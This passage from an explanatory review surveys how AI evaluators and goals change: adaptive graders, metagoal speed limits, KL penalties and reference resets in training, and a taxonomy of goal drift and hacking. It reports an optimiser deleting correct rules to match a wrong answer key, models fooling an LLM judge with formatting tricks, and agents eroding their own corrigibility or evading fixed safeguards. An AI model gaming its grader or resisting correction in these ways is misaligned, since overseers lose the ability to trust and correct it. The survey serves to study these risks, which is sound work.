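*DUET (2026)* argues that a grader has to adapt because the grading problem may change as the agent improves. The case of the reviewer that ended up accepting all 75 papers supports this argument. DUET's system alternates between updating the agent and updating its grader, with a limit on each update.

Changing the tasks can help even when humans still control the scoring. In another of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot to walk. One group of searches added obstacles over time, and the other kept the original task. The agents then had to write rewards that taught the robot to jump, which neither group had practised. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of the five without.

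Fixed tests can also contain mistakes. Wahi reports that an optimiser deleted correct legal compliance rules to make its output match one wrong label in an answer key. This is a reason for people to correct the test rather than let the system control it. Evolving evaluators wouldn't have helped, because they would be rewarded for repeating any wrong label among the known cases. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the set of cases is weak or biased, and that a good set confines them to the judgments it contains.

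Wahi argues that a language model shouldn't be the final judge of whether a system is improving. The results above fit a compromise in which the evaluator that guides everyday work can change, but a change is kept only if it passes a test that neither the evaluator nor the agent can edit. Iacob and colleagues also reserve another set of cases for the final measurement, because even a protected test becomes less informative after a search has used it many times to choose winners.

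### Where no ground truth exists

Some tasks have neither an answer key nor a collection of past verdicts. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent and its evaluator revise their own instructions during a single task, without outside feedback. The evaluator gathers evidence by inspecting the results. For example, it might at first check only that a budget spreadsheet has the right headings, and later learn to read the cells and recalculate the totals.

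A new evaluator can't be tested on known cases here, so a reviewer with fixed instructions compares its report with the old evaluator's report on the same outputs and judges which has better evidence. The reviewer does this twice, with the reports in opposite orders, and the new evaluator's report must win both times. The agent keeps a change to its own instructions only if the output it produced with the changed instructions wins similar comparisons. The task's requirements never change.

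Lin and colleagues tested this on 600 office tasks from AutomationBench:

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% |
| Red Queen method without known cases | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% |

Lin and colleagues tested the Red Queen method using observations from the task itself in place of the known cases. This is the closest available test of the method without ground truth, but it lasted only three rounds and included no comparison run with known cases.

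Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 points to Verify by Doing, but results typically varied by almost 2 points between runs. A separate test gives clearer evidence that the evaluator improved. Lin and colleagues gave the final evaluators the same six attempts per task that the initial evaluator had chosen from. The share of tasks on which the evaluator chose a passing attempt rose by 4.6 percentage points. Since the initial and final evaluators chose from the same attempts, the improvement must have come from better judgment.

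The improved evaluator still made many mistakes. According to the benchmark's scores, the method rejected 89% of the changes that made the agent's output worse, compared with 71% for the adapted Red Queen method. But of the accepted changes that made a measurable difference, about 22% made the output worse. In one case, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. The same language model played the agent, the evaluator and the reviewer, so all three could easily share such an error. The method also requires tasks that the agent can safely repeat, which rules out many actions with lasting effects.

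Lin and colleagues could calculate these error rates only because the benchmark had correct answers, which they consulted afterwards. When a task has no correct answers to consult, people can instead judge a random sample of outputs from the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and keep their verdicts where the system can't read or change them. If they approve 60 of 100 old outputs and 70 of 100 new ones, the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points, so even judging 200 outputs would not reliably distinguish a moderate improvement from luck.

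## Rules that limit how motives may change

An agent with permanently fixed values would keep its designers' mistakes. If its values can change, something else has to limit drift and inflation. One suggestion is to let motives change only gradually.

### The proposal for gradual change

Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, used the term "goal drift" for what happens when an agent keeps revising its own code and unintentionally ends up with different goals. He had no solution at the time. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving the agent a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change. Let G(t) be the agent's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal limits the change over each interval of length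 N to at most k:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) ≤ k

A stricter version requires each change to be smaller than the one before, by a factor c below 1:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

Under the first version, goals can keep evolving at a limited speed. The second should bring them almost to rest.

Goertzel prefers metagoals to unchangeable code. He expects an advanced agent's adaptable parts to find ways around its fixed parts, and thinks the agent could also persuade or bribe others to change them.

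In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) tentatively proposes gradual change, because a slightly altered version of a system is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over the current one, and small differences are easier to reason about than large ones. Bukatin suggests running new components slowly at first, installing them in only a few copies of the system, and keeping some older copies running unchanged.

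The idea therefore exists as an informal conjecture and a partly formal proposal. Neither writer reports testing it, and Goertzel only sketches his proofs.

His argument for the stricter version has a gap. It relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to any process that brings every two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such a process leads towards the same point from any start. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 leads towards 2 whatever the first number was. But an agent that takes smaller and smaller steps doesn't necessarily get closer to other agents. One agent could settle on chess and another on diamonds, and both would satisfy the metagoal. If the theorem did apply, all agents would end up with the same long-run pattern of goals whatever goals their designers had given them, so the metagoal would make goals stable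 without preserving the original ones.

For the version with the limit k, Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem, which requires that the agent's possible states stay within a bounded range, that a blend of two workable versions also works, and that small changes have small effects. Some pattern of behaviour then reproduces itself exactly, but the agent may never reach it, just as the points on a turning disc circle the centre without reaching it. Goertzel relies on the agent to search for a stable pattern, perhaps by simulating many variants of itself, but doubts that early human-level systems would have the resources. He sees a side benefit in that the agent would have to stay simple enough to predict its own behaviour.

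### A hundred small steps to indifference

A simple example shows how little a speed limit guarantees. An agent has a utility function u that gives its worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. At each step, it replaces another hundredth of u with the constant 1, so after n steps its function is

uₙ = (1 − n/100) × u + n/100

Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between the values they give to any outcome.

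| Step | Worst outcome | Best outcome | Distance from previous step | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Every step stays within a per-step limit of 0.01, but after 100 steps the agent values all outcomes equally. A limit of 0.05 on total change from the original values would stop the agent at step 5, when 95% of the difference in value between any two outcomes remains.

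The ranking of outcomes stays the same until the last step, because each earlier step shrinks all the gaps in utility by the same proportion. A perfect maximiser would make the same choices at step 99 as at the start, provided it couldn't affect how long it went on collecting utility. But an agent that overlooks differences of 0.02 or less stops preferring any outcome to another at step 98. It stops distinguishing between closer options sooner. If a careful plan and a hasty one start 0.1 apart, it stops distinguishing between them at step 80, when the gap reaches 0.02.

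The result also depends on how the rule measures distance. If the rule compared only the choices a perfect maximiser would make, the first 99 steps would count as no change and the last as a complete change. The rule would then stop the agent at step 99, which is too late for an agent that overlooks differences of 0.02.

Goertzel's stricter version can limit the total change. If the first step is 0.01 and each later step is at most c = 0.9 times the one before, the total can't exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. With c = 0.99, the limit rises to 1, which is the whole scale. Goertzel also expects random events to keep disturbing the agent's goals, so that changes settle at some small size instead of vanishing. Over 1,000 steps of 0.001, an agent would typically move about 0.03 if the directions were random, but it could cross the whole scale if every step went the same way.

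In the most flexible version, the agent may also gradually change the measure d. If it shrank d by 1% per step, after 230 steps the rule would allow a change ten times the original limit. This resembles value inflation, except that the agent now judges its changes more leniently.

Limiting how far an agent's values may move from the original ones requires a stored copy of the originals that the agent can't edit. Even a small allowance can affect close decisions. With a limit of 0.05, the agent could lower its value for the careful plan from 0.60 to 0.55 and raise its value for the hasty one from 0.50 to 0.55, making the two equal.

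### What the extra time is worth

Gradual change gives outsiders time to notice a problem and reverse it, but how much time depends on how long each step takes. A hundred steps take over three months at one step a day but less than two minutes at one a second. Goertzel's rule limits change per unit of time, so designers would have to choose an interval long enough for people to respond.

People also need a copy of the original agent to compare later versions with. Suppose an inspector can detect only differences of 0.05 or more. The inspector would never notice the slide to the constant function by comparing each day's version with the previous day's, but would notice it on the fifth day by comparing that day's version with the original.

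Noticing a change may not be enough to undo it. When Tallam restored an agent's old description but left its memory in place, 68% of the measured shift remained. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's own edits can also weaken later corrections. An agent that gradually became less corrigible would therefore use up the time that the speed limit was meant to provide for correcting it.

Goertzel suggests that an agent might loosen the limit when its ordinary goals have gone badly unmet for a long time, or abandon it when it could not otherwise survive or grow. These exceptions are dangerous because a hedonistic agent gains most from lowering its standards when it is failing, which is also when the exceptions would apply.

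Some systems may stop changing without any such rule. In Stroganov's experiment, models free to rewrite their prompts in any way settled on a final version more often than models told to pursue particular improvements. None of the models adopted values aimed at deception, manipulation or harm. But they had no other task to fail at, so the experiment put little pressure on their values.

### The same choice in model training

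Developers who train language models face a similar choice between limiting each step and limiting the total distance. They usually measure change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same responses:

KL(p, q) = sum over responses of p × log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 when the two versions agree. If one version is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the other gives them 73% and 27% of the time, the divergence of the second from the first is about 0.11.

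*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits each update:

KL(old model, new model) ≤ δ

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates a related result for language models. If each update maximises its estimated benefit minus a penalty for the update's size, the expected reward never falls. This guarantee applies to the reward used in training, so it gives no protection if that reward is wrong.

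The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limits the largest change in any situation, but the paper's practical method limits the average change. If the average limit is 0.01, an agent's behavior in a situation that arises once in a thousand cases could change by 10 while its behavior everywhere else stays the same, which is enough to turn an even choice between two responses into near-certainty.

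Limiting how much each update can change a model doesn't have to change where training ends. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a method for training simulated robots and proves that its limit on each update leaves the optimum of the training objective unchanged. In experiments, performance dropped significantly without the limit, while a very tight limit slowed learning. This is good evidence that small steps can make learning more stable, but the proof suggests they may not keep a model near its starting point.

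For that purpose, developers often keep a copy of the starting model as a fixed reference. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a known formula for the best possible result:

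new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds between any two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a weak penalty hardly limits the end point.

Developers can also reset the reference to the current model from time to time. In ProRL, a training method from 2025, Liu and colleagues did this when the reward stopped rising. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the purpose was to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. They show that after k complete stages of training, the best result is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of only β/k. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. Its probability of giving the rewarded response is then:

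| Completed stages | Fixed reference | Reference reset after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.99% |

The resets produce the same kind of drift as the hundred small steps. Each stage stays close to its own reference, but its distance from the first reference has no limit.

In practice, resets can do better than this formula suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise posts and used a separate reward model to judge the results. For one model, resetting the reference raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two others also made large gains, while the fourth did slightly worse. Weakening the penalty instead did not produce the same improvement. The researchers attribute the gains to long training between resets, which they say leads a model to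 regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward, and where the reward is more accurate. In further experiments on following general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference for only one of three model sizes.

Resets make sense when the desired behaviour is far from the starting point. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason almost entirely in another language, which a fixed reference would discourage. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the resets and the penalty together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

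Ackermann and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence for limiting how far a model may move from the original. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with another language model judging its answers. Its true accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with a penalty for distance from a fixed reference, but fell to 1.9% without one. Models trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge, for example with extra brackets and formatting tags.

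The penalty can lower performance when the reward is reliable. When a program checked the answers instead, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% without the penalty but only 44.2% with it. Instead of tying the model to a reference, the researchers' preferred method steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply. It reached 67.8% with the unreliable judge.

All these methods limit changes in what a model is likely to write, which is an imperfect guide to changes in its goals. A model might change a single word, from "refuse" to "approve", and still stay close to its reference on average. It might also behave as before on the training examples but differently elsewhere.

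### Four ways for goals to change

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish four kinds of change, two of them accidental and two deliberate.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to want different things | A person learns to like mushrooms | Write fixed goals into the agent |
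| Representation drift | The agent reinterprets what its goals refer to | Someone decides that cows count as pets | Let new motives form by association |
| Motivation hacking | The agent rewrites its goals to make them easier to meet | A person accepts an implant that produces constant bliss | Judge forecasts by current goals |
| Representation hacking | The agent makes its goals appear to be met | An agent that values rabbits simulates them | Also define goals so that simulations don't count |

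Fixing an agent's goals prevents motivation drift, but its behavior still depends on the exact meaning of what its designers wrote. An agent told to make diamonds might change what it makes after learning more about the structure of matter. One told to make people happy might start with ordinary kindness and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. Neither change in behavior alters the stored goal, so neither would violate a rule that covers only changes to the goal.

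People have some protection against this because their secondary goals can acquire a value of their own. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses the faith that first motivated them to help the poor but continues to believe in helping them.

The same flexibility lets people acquire motives that nobody would have chosen for them. Herd and colleagues observe that people pursue wealth, redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. In an artificial agent, value could also spread from real rabbits to close simulations of them. A remedy for representation drift can therefore make both motivation drift and representation hacking more likely.

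Preventing motivation hacking also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to plan as a realistic agent does. Herd and colleagues point out that people seem to plan this way for only some decisions. For many others, people rely on learned associations between situations and rewards, which take much less computation. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an agent uses quick associations to decide what to think about, but makes a full forecast before it acts, especially before it modifies itself.

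The case that remedies can conflict rests on arguments and everyday examples, so it shows how conflicts could arise but not how often they would. Some conflicts may be avoidable. For instance, an agent could form new motives by association but still be required to stay within a fixed distance of its original priorities.

### How far people are a useful model

Despite these risks, Herd and colleagues see attractions in a motivational system like ours. They argue that most people, given almost unlimited power, would probably improve other people's material lives dramatically, though they present this as arguable and offer no evidence. Ordinary behavior is weak evidence of what people would do with such power, because people usually depend on others' cooperation and approval.

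Human experience doesn't much support a limit on how fast motives may change either. Some people who hate drugs later use them, and some of those people later turn against drugs again. Each change can feel reasonable at the time and still lead to motives the person would once have rejected. People also have only crude ways of altering their own motives, whereas a program might have direct access to the numbers or text that contain its goals.

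Loosemore has proposed borrowing a different feature of human motivation. As Herd and colleagues understand his proposal, an agent would attach some motivational value to a very large number of concepts. No single concept would control its behaviour, so a sudden change in the meaning of one would have little effect. If the agent mistook smiling faces for happiness, for example, its concern for health, consent, friendship and what people said they wanted would give it many reasons not to act on that mistake.

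Averaging many motives limits the effect of a change in any one of them. If 1,000 motives have equal weight and one motive's score for an action changes from 0 to 1, the action's overall score rises by only 0.001.

Unrelated errors in the verdicts would mostly cancel, but errors with a common cause would not, as with wrong majority votes in self-training. The motives might well share an error, such as a mistaken theory of human welfare, because the same agent interprets all of them. A majority doesn't prevent gradual change either. An agent that replaced one motive a day would have none of the original 1,000 left within three years, even though each replacement would barely affect the total.

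Having many motives also does not prevent an agent from inflating its values if it can edit all of the motives at once. It could set every verdict to 1 as easily as it could adopt a single constant function. Loosemore's proposal therefore addresses sudden reinterpretation better than deliberate inflation, and its success depends on whether the motives are independent.

### Comparing the rules

A rule can require proof that a change is beneficial instead of limiting how far motives may change. In the hundred-step example, a rule that demanded a definite gain would block the first step, because that step changes no choices. A rule that accepted any harmless change would allow 99 steps.

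The function used in the proof also matters. By the chess agent's original function, giving up good play would lower its value from 5 to 1.4, a loss of 3.6. By the function it has after 99 steps, the same loss is only 0.036. A test with a margin of error of 0.05 would detect the loss only if it used the original function.

Some rules require an agent to get outside approval for certain changes to its goals. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes five layers of goals, from highest to lowest: permanent safety rules, the founding mission, the owner's goal, self-improvement aims and the current task. A lower layer can narrow a higher one but can't override it. The agent may adopt a new subgoal without approval only if the subgoal is reversible, has a limited time or budget, includes a measurable test of success, adds no permissions and stays within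 the existing goals. Changes to the mission, the intended users or the agent's degree of autonomy need the owner's approval.

Because the upper layers stay in place, this design limits both the size of each change and how far the agent can move from its original mission. But an agent could still neglect most of its mission by repeatedly narrowing it. For example, a bakery assistant might go from serving customers to reducing waste, and then to baking almost nothing.

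Fixed values have the best theoretical support, but the experimental results are mixed. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, fixing the values helped the openness agents and hindered the conservation agents. On Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, the openness statement lost its advantage even when the values were fixed, so the choice of values may matter little if a model can't use them well.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | Evidence |
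|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Changes to the stated goals | Preserves mistakes and leaves room for reinterpretation | Proof for ideal realistic agents; mixed results from Liang and colleagues |
| Gradual change | Sudden changes that people have no time to stop | Delays good changes and doesn't limit the end point | Sketched proofs by Goertzel; more stable learning in model training |
| Limited distance from the original | A long series of small changes that ends far away | Blocks large improvements; needs a protected copy and a good measure | Less reward hacking in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, which limited behaviour, not goals |
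| Proof of benefit | Changes that fail the chosen test | Rejects good changes that it can't confirm | Theorems by Schmidhuber and by Wang and colleagues; in Cai and colleagues' trial, the test accepted 2 of 288 changes |
| Outside approval | Changes that people recognise as harmful | Takes people's time and depends on their judgment | Mostly proposed designs; Hudson's tests of whether agents accept shutdown |

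Designers can combine these rules, but a combination can still fail if it lets the reference move. Suppose an agent must stay within 0.05 of its reference, and a person may approve a new reference each time it reaches that limit. Twenty approvals are enough for the agent to reach the constant function. An approver who sees only the current and proposed references will think the tenth change is as small as the first. If the approver also saw the original reference, they could tell that granting the tenth request would leave the agent caring half as much about every difference as it originally did.
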